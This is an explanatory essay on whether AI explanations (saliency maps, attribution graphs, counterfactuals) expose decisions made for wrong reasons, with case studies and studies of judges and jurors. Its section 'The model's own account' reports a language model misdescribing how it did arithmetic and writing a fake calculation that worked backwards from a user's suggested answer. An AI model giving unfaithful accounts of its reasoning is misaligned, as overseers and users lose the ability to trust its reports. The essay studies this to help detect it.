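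They tried this on an image classifier's label "ox", listing proper reasons for the label, such as curved horns, and improper ones, such as palm trees. The units that mattered for "ox" included some for palm trees, carts and Indian people, presumably because many of the training photographs showed farmers working with oxen. To test whether these things influenced the label, the researchers generated pictures of them without any ox. Real photographs of oxen scored higher for "ox" than pictures containing only one of the three in more than 98% of pairings. When the pictures contained all three, the figure fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five labels for more than half of these pictures. The three cues therefore did influence the label, but only weakly unless they occurred together.

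The auditor of a face recognition system could search for "screen glare" in the same way. This works only if the second model can recognise glare, and a person must still inspect any units that match nothing on the auditor's list. Even the published labels can be unclear. Dreyer and colleagues give the number 179 in the same layer both to a unit for long-furred animals on grass and to the one for Indian people. That could be a misprint or a unit with two meanings, and a reader of the audit can't tell which.

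Switching units off is a stricter test. In a skin cancer classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found units for reddish skin, plasters and rulers, none of which should affect a diagnosis. They removed 40 of the 512 units in the layer before the output, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% when they added a red tint to pictures of harmless lesions. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the tint. The 40 units evidently didn't contain everything the network had learned about redness, so an explanation that named only those units would have been incomplete.

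Part of the difficulty is that single units often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these by rewriting a layer's activations x as a sum,

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern across the layer's units, and each a is the strength of one feature. Training rewards a close match to x and penalises the use of many features, so only a few are active for any one image. Ideally, a unit that responds to both burritos and dogs would take part in two separate features. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied the technique to the representations in image classifiers, models that handle both images and text, and image generators, and reports interpretable features. The pointing and describing tests by Colin and colleagues showed that some features are easier for people to interpret than others.

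Even when people can interpret a network's features, its decision may not depend on them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on a network that identifies types of aircraft. Blurring the parts of a photograph marked by selected features weakened the evidence for the prediction more than blurring random parts did. But suppressing the features themselves had a much smaller effect and never changed the final prediction, probably because other features carried much of the same evidence. An explanation can therefore be right about where the network found its evidence but overstate the importance of the feature it names.

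### A test on people without training

Achtibat and colleagues tested their explanations on online crowdworkers, who needed no knowledge of AI. The researchers trained two classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with a border and had to decide whether the border had influenced the prediction. Each of the five explanation methods had 25 participants.

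| Explanation | Noticed the border's influence when there was one | Correctly saw no influence when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. The combined method clearly helped, although people still blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had played no part. That error rate would concern a vendor wrongly accused of using a spurious cue.

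People couldn't tell which explanations were helping them. Those who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing but were the most confident, at about 77%, compared with 76% for the combined method. People also rated the combined explanations the least clear, probably because there was more to take in.

The task was easier than most real reviews because the participants knew which flaw to look for. Someone examining Dillon's match would not have been told to look for screen glare. The participants were also not lawyers or auditors, who might read more carefully than people paid by the task.

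### Why scores on words miss the middle step

Attribution has a further limitation in language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. It scores only the tokens in the prompt, so it may not show how the model reached its answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Attribution would probably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital". But the model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The scores might be the same either way, and "Texas" can't get a score because it isn't in the prompt.

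Suppose a language model rejects a job applicant, and an attribution method gives the phrase "career break" the highest score. The score doesn't show what the model inferred from the phrase, and that inference can be what matters in law. The employer may have a defence if the model inferred that her skills were out of date, but she may have a discrimination claim if it inferred that she had children.

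### How an attribution graph is built

Attribution graphs are an attempt to show such middle steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which Anthropic developed:

1. Train a *replacement model*. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers of ordinary units that process it. The researchers replace the ordinary units with sparse features. These resemble a sparse autoencoder's features, but they imitate what the layers compute and don't just rewrite the activations.
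2. Run it on one prompt and correct it. Wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's, add an error term that makes up the difference. Keep the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original.
3. Compute the links. The link from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times a weight, as with income and debts at the toy lender.
4. Prune. Remove the features and links that contribute little to the output.
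5. Look at texts in which each remaining feature is active, name it, and group similar ones.
6. Change some of these features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

Step 6 is necessary because the graph describes the replacement model, not the original. Without the corrections, the best replacement for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. With the corrections, the outputs match exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of graph, notes that this match holds only for the given input. The error terms guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

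### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built the graph for the Dallas prompt using a replacement model with 30 million features. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates a group the researchers call "say a capital". The two routes meet in "say Austin" features, which raise the score for "Austin". The graph also links "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

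The researchers then changed features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with words that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

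The last result is the strongest evidence for the middle step, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would give no reason to expect Sacramento. But the tests have weaknesses. The researchers suppress a feature by setting it to a negative value, which it never has in normal use. The model may therefore react partly to the unusual state, much as the breast scan classifier probably reacted to black squares. The design of the experiment also guarantees that some effects on other features will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

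### How often does a graph help?

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. An expert who shows a court one clear graph should say how many others they made and left out.

Some of the failures have known causes. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that it answered "B" because of a feature active just after that option, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. The choice depended on attention, which the method keeps fixed and doesn't explain. In other graphs, error terms take the place of the important features. The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, although a decision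 can depend on a feature staying inactive, such as one that would have made the model say it didn't know.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of switching off a feature in the original model. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects on other features was 0.72, which is fairly good. But errors in predicting whole patterns of activation grew over successive layers, making predictions much worse for distant layers.

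For these reasons, a graph is weak evidence that something did *not* happen. If the graph for the rejected job applicant contained no feature for motherhood, that feature might still be hidden in an error term or in the attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that failing to find a problem in a safety audit should change an auditor's mind only slightly.

Reading the graphs takes skill, since even a pruned graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, before any tests. Ameisen and colleagues used language models to score how interpretable the features were, which doesn't show whether a judge could follow them. A court would probably see a simplified diagram with perhaps ten labelled boxes, and would depend on whoever chose them.

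### Graphs since 2025

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of popular models whose weights are public. An outside expert can therefore make a graph without the developer's help if the disputed system uses one of those models. The developer still controls access to any model whose weights are secret.

Researchers have since extended the method to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that takes in both images and text, and relies on human experts to work out the final diagram. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator and warns that a graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict the original model. It tests for this by switching off one feature at a time in the unmodified generator and comparing the effect on the other features with the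 graph's predictions. This is a sensible standard for expert evidence too, although the 86 features whose graphs the paper tested came from its own case studies, not a random sample.

### The model's own account

A model's own account of how it reached an answer is far easier to obtain, but it can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had correctly added 36 and 59. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph showed that one route had estimated the total at about 92 and another had computed the last digit, 5, which together gave 95. Training had taught the model to produce the kind of explanation people write, and this was a separate skill from adding.

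Reasoning that a model writes out before answering can also be unfaithful. In one example, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute, and multiply it by 5. The user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and giving that as the cosine. On an easier problem, a square root that it could compute, its written steps matched the graph.

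These examples show that written reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful, but they don't show how often each happens, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model. Researchers are still looking for ways to tell faithful reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes comparing the written steps with graphs of the model's internal computation.

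A reviewer can sometimes expose unfaithful reasoning without a graph. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer that the user suggested for the cosine problem, the model changed its written calculation to reach the new answer. For the square root, it kept to the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Anyone who can submit prompts to a model can run this test. They could, for example, tell a model that screens job applicants that the hiring manager has already rejected an applicant, and then tell it that the manager liked her.

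## When have these methods exposed a decision made for the wrong reason?

Engineers call a system that gets right answers for a wrong reason a "Clever Hans", after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of experts apparently verified the performance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answer. Hans failed, because he had been reading cues in the questioner's posture.

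Saliency maps and feature visualisations have helped to expose several image classifiers that relied on spurious cues. In the convincing cases, a map or visualisation made somebody suspicious, and a separate test like Pfungst's then confirmed the suspicion.

### A tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues describe the best-known case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They examined a classifier that recognised horses very well. It had been trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For some horse photographs, the LRP map marked the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the photograph's source, and hardly marked the horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the link between the tags and horses.

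The researchers then tested the suspicion in two ways. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse". The second test is stronger evidence because nothing else in that picture could have suggested a horse.

The classifier that relied on the tag was an older type based on Fisher vectors, not a neural network, although papers about neural networks often cite this case. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a neural network on the same collection. The network's map marked the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag barely changed its output.

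But the neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so software padded the edges of other photographs. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise them. The researchers missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. They found it only when a program grouped similar maps, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output. A judge who sees only one map would be even less likely to notice such a pattern.

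### X-rays from two sources

Early in the pandemic, several teams published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way. The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, while about 112,000 X-rays of patients without it came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any systematic difference between the two sources to tell which patients had COVID-19.

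The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. To find out why, the researchers made saliency maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but also the edges of the image, arrows added to it, and the letters that radiographers use to label the patient's left or right side.

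To test the letters' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the other. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect than the letters. In another test, they moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to be in the COVID-19 X-rays. This multiplied the odds by about 700.

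Testing a network on data from another source doesn't catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both the original and the new data, a network that relied on sex would look accurate on both. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and shortcuts were a major reason.

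Researchers can also expose a shortcut without any map. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a study in which covering the lungs made no difference to how well certain networks classified COVID-19. In another, a system that detected Alzheimer's disease from recordings of speech was nearly 100% accurate when given only the silent parts. These tests are better evidence than a map, but researchers have to think of them first.

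### Dumbbells with arms

The most famous example from feature visualisation was never tested. In *Inceptionism*, three Google engineers, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), made pictures of what activated a network's "dumbbell" output. The pictures contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. The engineers suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

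That is a reasonable guess, but the pictures fit two possibilities. The network might fail to recognise a dumbbell lying on a rack, or it might recognise one but give a higher score when there is an arm too. Testing it on photographs of dumbbells on racks, and of arms holding other things, would distinguish the two.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Neural networks can detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans fairly well. Software often removes the skull from the scans first, and in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) suspected that this step gave the networks an unintended cue. They used 990 scans from patients and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. Their LRP maps marked the outline of the brain left after the skull was removed, rather than the texture of the tissue.

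To check this, they reduced the scans to pure black and white, which removes the texture, and trained new networks. Accuracy was 78% to 82%, depending on where they drew the line between black and white, compared with 82% for the ordinary scans without skulls. The texture was therefore hardly needed. The outline may not have been a spurious cue, though, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and an outline shows some of that shrinkage.

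*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested networks with edited images before turning to saliency maps. Its program edits a chest X-ray to show a disease the patient doesn't have. When publicly available networks that look for many conditions at once were given the edited X-rays, adding one condition also raised their predictions for others. Even in the least affected network, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. Saliency maps for another network supported this finding by marking the added disease when the network was predicting something else. Some of the increase may have been correct, because radiologists who checked the edited X-rays found that the program had often enlarged the heart when the edit didn't call for it.

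*Seeing Why* (2026) describes a case from November 2026 involving small experimental classifiers designed for quantum and optical hardware. The maps for one classifier showed that its evidence for "leopard" ran along the top edge of the picture. The researchers measured the pictures and found that the top row of the leopard photographs had an average brightness of 50, against 150 for the other classes. A border two pixels wide held a median of 89% of the net evidence for "leopard". The researchers trimmed 4% off every side to remove the dark frame. Their measurements prove that the cue was in the data, but are weaker evidence that the classifier depended on it. Darkening the top edge of other animals' pictures would test that more directly.

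### Planted cues

These are all shortcuts that somebody found, so they can't show how many others people have missed. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted the cues themselves to study that problem.

They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates the stage of a child's bone development. They added a cue to the training images for one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then took images that lacked the cue and that the network had put in another class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They treated the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

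The researchers compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the cue. On their similarity measure, 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar, and unrelated images score close to 0. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag | Network relies on the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
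| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The first column shows that the maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it to a large extent when the network ignored it. For the dog photographs, gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). Someone who saw the tag marked could easily conclude that a sound network had relied on it. The maps hardly marked the blur at all.

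A reviewer may also have only images without the cue. No map can mark a tag that isn't there, so the reviewer has to judge whether the rest of the map looks suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from normal and flawed networks for the same clean hand X-rays. For guided backpropagation the similarity was 0.75, so the flaw barely showed. For the other three methods it was between 0.35 and 0.39, so the maps did differ. That difference is little help in practice, because a reviewer normally has only one network and can't tell what its maps would have looked like without the flaw.

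The team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some learned beforehand that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. A control group saw only the predictions. The others saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or TCAV scores, which measure how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has chosen. The table shows the median ratings for flawed networks.

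| What people saw | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores tended to reject the flawed networks. TCAV is limited here because it tests only the concepts somebody thought to include.

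### Replies

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied within the year that some explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown, and proposed a common score for comparing different kinds of explanation in that situation. Like Adebayo and colleagues' study, it compares explanations of networks with and without the flaw. A good score therefore shows that the explanations contain a trace of the flaw, but not that a person would notice it in a single network.

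Looking at many maps together seems more promising for a reviewer. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises the maps for a collection of images and reports finding shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. Some of these shortcuts had almost no effect on accuracy, so ordinary performance tests might have missed them. The aeroplane padding was found in a similar way.

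Another approach is to look at the network's later layers. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes networks that classify skin lesions, some of them trained on melanoma pictures with a planted microscope artefact. The early layers responded to the artefact in both the flawed and clean networks because it was in the picture. Comparing the artefact's importance layer by layer clearly distinguished the flawed networks from the clean ones.

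### Would the tag have lit up anyway?

The false alarms raise an awkward question about the horse photographs. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) investigated it in *Feature salience*, using 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks on pictures in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful cue. They trained a second group on pictures in which half of each species had the watermark, which made it useless as a cue. They trained a third group on pictures without watermarks.

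The first group did learn the shortcut. Their performance score, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs. The researchers made maps with five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study. In all three groups, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was there, and about the average when it wasn't. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the network had learned from useful or useless watermarks explained only 2% to 3%.

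The scores were highest for the networks that had never seen a watermark. A bright, sharp-edged object apparently attracts high scores whatever the network has learned. Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network, used each method's default settings, and ignored the scores' plus and minus signs.

The finding about the horses still holds because it rests on the tests with the Ferrari and the missing tags. The neural network's map for the same photograph also marked the horse and rider, so the maps in that study weren't just marking whatever stood out. But if Lapuschkin and colleagues had stopped at the first map, they would have had little evidence that the classifier relied on the tag.

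### Cues without a location

Saliency maps suit a cue that occupies a few pixels. They work badly for one that is spread over the whole image, like the sepia colour that LIME can't explain. Suppose a network's output is just the average brightness of a photograph with n pixels:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n.

Suppose a network's output is the average brightness of a photograph's n pixels. The gradient is 1/n for every pixel, so a gradient map is one uniform shade. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel a score of xᵢ/n, where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness, so the map is a copy of the photograph. If the photograph shows a pale face against a dark wall, the face is bright in the map too. Every score is correct, but a viewer will probably think that the network recognised the face.

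Clark and colleagues tested this kind of cue by darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures relied heavily on lightness, and their performance score fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the label. Yet for four of the five methods, the share of attribution given to lightness depended on how bright the test picture was, and hardly at all on whether the network had learned the cue.

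The blur that Adebayo and colleagues planted had a location, since it covered only the background, but the maps still didn't reveal it. Blur is a lack of contrast between neighbouring pixels, so no single pixel is blurred, and a method that tends to mark sharp edges will probably miss it. Even a map that marked the whole background wouldn't show that the blur was the reason for the decision.

Explaining a decision in terms other than pixels can help expose a wrong reason. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a simple system that finds faulty products by comparing their photographs with those of sound ones. The pixel maps mostly marked the real defects, but some of the score came from the background for no apparent reason. When the researchers instead split the score according to how fine the image detail was, they found that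 the background's share came mainly from very fine detail. They then had the software shrink the photographs with a method that smooths such detail away. The system missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the image quality had improved.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes earlier work by the same team on Alzheimer's scans, in which networks had used traces of the patient's sex and race that were hard to locate and invisible to people. The team found this by comparing the maps for the disease with maps from networks that predicted sex or race.

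A reviewer can also search the data for a particular cue. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays using detectors for cues such as sharpness and contrast. In COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast differed between patients with and without the disease. The three collections assembled by medical professionals had no such differences. A network trained on COVIDx could have learned to use those differences, but only a test on the network itself would show whether it had.

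## What do judges, lawyers and lay people make of these explanations?

An engineer can follow up a suspicious map with an experiment, but most reviewers can only read the explanation. It might make them feel informed, help them predict what the system will do with other inputs, or help them notice its mistakes. Suppose the toy lender refuses an applicant and gives "debts too high" as the reason. She may find that clear. To predict the system, though, she would have to work out what score she would have received with half the debts. To detect an error, she would have to notice, for example, that one of the debts in her file belongs to somebody else.

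These outcomes don't always go together. In the experiment with black borders by Achtibat and colleagues, the people who saw integrated gradients were the most confident but did little better than guessing. So it matters which outcome a study measured, and how people feel is the easiest to measure with a questionnaire.

### Lay people comparing face recognition models

In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) tested error detection on the kind of system that matched Robert Dillon. They trained a fair face recognition network on a balanced set of synthetic faces, along with two biased networks. Light-skinned faces appeared only from the front in one biased network's training set, and dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front in the other's. Forty people then each compared LRP maps from different networks 32 times.

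People chose the fair network 52.8% of the time, close to guessing, when the alternative was the network with the skewed dark-skinned faces. When the alternative was the network with the skewed light-skinned faces, they chose the biased network 58.1% of the time, and guessing would produce a result that lopsided only about five times in a thousand. That calculation treats every choice as independent, although each person made many, so the evidence that the maps misled people is somewhat weaker than it looks, and the evidence that they helped is weaker still. People's confidence varied with the pairing but didn't reliably follow which network was fair.

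This is perhaps less surprising than it sounds, because a map shows which pixels mattered for one face, while this kind of bias lies in how a network treats many faces. A table of error rates by skin tone and pose would show it. People who see only maps have to guess what a fair network's maps look like, and there is no obvious reason why those maps should be recognisable.

### Eight judges and a risk score

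Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, recruited eight sitting judges from two American states, with an average of 16 years on the bench. All already worked with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that courts consult when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The tool is a simple points system, not a neural network. It turns nine facts, such as age and past failures to appear in court, into two scores from 1 to 6, and a further table turns the scores into recommended release conditions.

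The judges thought aloud on a video call while deciding what to do with invented defendants, averaging 4.4 each. After each decision they saw counterfactual explanations, which listed single changes to the defendant's record that would have changed the tool's recommendation. The researchers had run the tool on every possible combination of the nine facts, so these explanations matched its behaviour exactly, and any problems with them were not caused by a lack of faithfulness.

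At first the judges thought the changes were real. One judge, looking at an explanation that mentioned one missed court date instead of two, asked whether that was now the defendant's record. Others couldn't see how the same person's record could have changed in ways that made the recommendation both stricter and more lenient. Once the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges ignored the explanations, and one asked the question that became the paper's title.

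The instructions might have been at fault, so the second group of four judges got a live presentation with examples of how to use the information. Nearly all of them could then correctly explain what a counterfactual was, but this still didn't alter their decisions.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Judges are used to asking whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, not what would have happened if the defendant had been somebody with a shorter criminal record. Their reaction is partly defensible, since they had to decide about the person in front of them, but the explanations did bear on how much weight the tool's recommendation deserved. If a defendant aged 22 would have got a milder recommendation at 23, a judge might reasonably treat the case as borderline. Only one of the eight reasoned this way, saying that a large jump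 after one small change would raise doubts about "the underlying math".

Mistaking a hypothetical conviction for a real one is the more dangerous error, because a judge could jail somebody over it. Yacoby and colleagues think this would probably violate the defendant's right to due process.

The study included only eight judges, and they had told the researchers that they paid more attention to the charge and the record than to the scores, so explaining the scores could change little. The study also doesn't show that counterfactuals are useless to people like CK, because the judges were answering a different question. A refused customer wants to know what she could change, and a counterfactual can tell her.

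Most other research with judges collects their opinions. Irish Legal News' *New research explores judicial attitudes to AI* reports some scepticism in focus groups with 12 senior British judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. For *AI and Transparency in Judicial Decision Making* (2026), Dancy and Zalnieriute interviewed judges and lawyers about what judges must disclose when they rely on predictive tools. Focus groups and interviews can show what judges want from an explanation, but not whether it would help them notice a wrong output.

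### A legal expert reading highlighted passages

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, used real judgments to train a language network to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. It scored 0.77 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. They then used two methods to pick out the passages that supposedly mattered most to each prediction. MaRC looks for a short selection of text that is enough to preserve the prediction and whose removal would undermine it. ISR scores words with several attribution methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, and for each case keeps the selection that changes the prediction most when hidden.

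The human part of the study used ten cases about fair trials or private life. A legal expert who knew that the Court had found a violation, but hadn't seen its reasoning, chose the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert then read only the passages that the first expert and each method had selected, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that there had been one.

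ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or stopped just short of the legally important words. The first expert had chosen fewer, longer passages, often whole paragraphs that told the story in order.

Yet MaRC did well on automatic tests of faithfulness. It scored 0.78, against 0.45 for random passages, where a higher score means that removing the passages lowers the network's confidence more. So the expert mostly rejected passages that, on this test, did matter to the network. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about explanations that look right but are false, and this may be the opposite case. If a network really does rely on scraps of text, an explanation made of scraps is accurate, and a lawyer who finds it absurd has learned something useful about the prediction.

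That reading needs some caution. In a different test, which retrains the network without the selected words, ISR ranked above MaRC, but neither ranked first. Some of the scraps also came from where the methods cut the text, which has little to do with how the network processes a case, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Only one expert judged the passages, despite the plural in the paper's title. A team of four had worked out the guidelines. Even this small exercise cost thousands of euros. Namazov and colleagues tried replacing the expert with three openly available language models, but the best agreement with the expert was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The margin of error ran from 0.05 to 0.71.

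The expert judged whether the passages were convincing, which is closest to feeling informed. The Court had found a violation in all ten cases, and nobody asked the expert to tell the network's correct predictions from its mistakes. Adding cases that the network got wrong would have tested whether the expert could do this.

### Mock jurors and a match score

For *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023), Rogers and Vanderplas had Americans who were eligible for jury service read testimony from an invented trial for attempted robbery. The only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and his gun. The researchers varied the firearms examiner's conclusion (match, no match or inconclusive), whether an algorithm backed it up, and whether the testimony included pictures. The algorithm compares scratches on the bullets and gives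 a score from 0 to 1. Somebody who had helped develop it testified about how it worked and its limitations.

Of the 569 people in the analysis, 508 (89%) rated the reliability of the examiner's comparison in the top two of seven categories. Of the 259 who read about the algorithm, 250 found its expert moderately or extremely credible, but only 61% rated their understanding of the algorithm 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, compared with 81% for the examiner's own method. At least a third of this group therefore found the expert credible while rating their own understanding of the algorithm no higher than 3.

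Algorithms and pictures may still affect jurors. Nearly everybody chose the top of the scale, so the ratings had no room to rise. Rogers and Vanderplas compare this to an exam with an average mark of 95, which can't distinguish good students from very good ones. They suggest giving future participants more reason for doubt, for instance with a stronger cross-examination about error rates and wrongful convictions.

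The verdicts were fairly sensible. After a match, 62% would have convicted, compared with 7% after an inconclusive result and 5% after no match. Those who acquitted despite a match put the chance that the gun was used in the crime at 76% on average, but the chance that the defendant committed it at only 60%. They apparently understood that matching a gun to a crime doesn't show who fired it. There was no sign that people mistook the algorithm's score for the probability of guilt, which is mildly reassuring about numbers like Dillon's "93% match". But the algorithm always agreed with the examiner, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice a mistaken match.

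Earlier studies that Rogers and Vanderplas review are less reassuring about how people respond to numbers. In one, researchers told mock jurors how many times more probable the resemblance between two fingerprints was if the same person had left both than if different people had. The figure varied from 10 to 100,000, but the jurors' estimates of how likely the defendant was to be the source did not differ significantly.

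How a number is stated can also matter. In a study of DNA evidence, 61% of people could work out how many members of a population of 500,000 would match when given the rate as a frequency (such as 1 in 1,000), but only 42% could when given it as a probability (such as 0.001). The fingerprint figures are also easy to misread as the probability that the defendant left the print, when they describe how probable the resemblance is.

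Earlier research on how pictures affect people's judgments is mixed. In one experiment, people were more likely to believe that they had "fed" an animal in a game if the question came with a photograph of the animal, whether or not they had fed it. In another series of experiments, brain scans had no effect on mock jurors' judgments about a defendant's state of mind. None of these experiments tested saliency maps.

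### Explanations that helped

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) found that counterfactuals can work well with lay people. They trained a simple model to predict reoffending from real American records, with race as one of the inputs. They asked 160 online workers to each rate how fairly the model had treated six people. For two of the six, changing the person's race would have changed the prediction.

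Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two described the model in general, either by showing how much weight each input carried or by giving statistics about the training data. The other two were about the particular person: counterfactuals listed which changes to the person's details would have changed the prediction, and the other kind showed what had happened to similar people. Participants gave lower fairness ratings when race had changed the prediction, and the gap was larger with explanations of the particular case. The contrast between counterfactuals and input weights was the clearest statistically.

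A counterfactual in this study could state that a man would have got a better prediction if he had been white. This was practically the result of a discrimination test, so participants had little left to work out. Even so, it lowered the ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race, and about a third of participants thought it fair or were neutral. An explanation can show what a model did, but whether readers think it was wrong depends on their own views.

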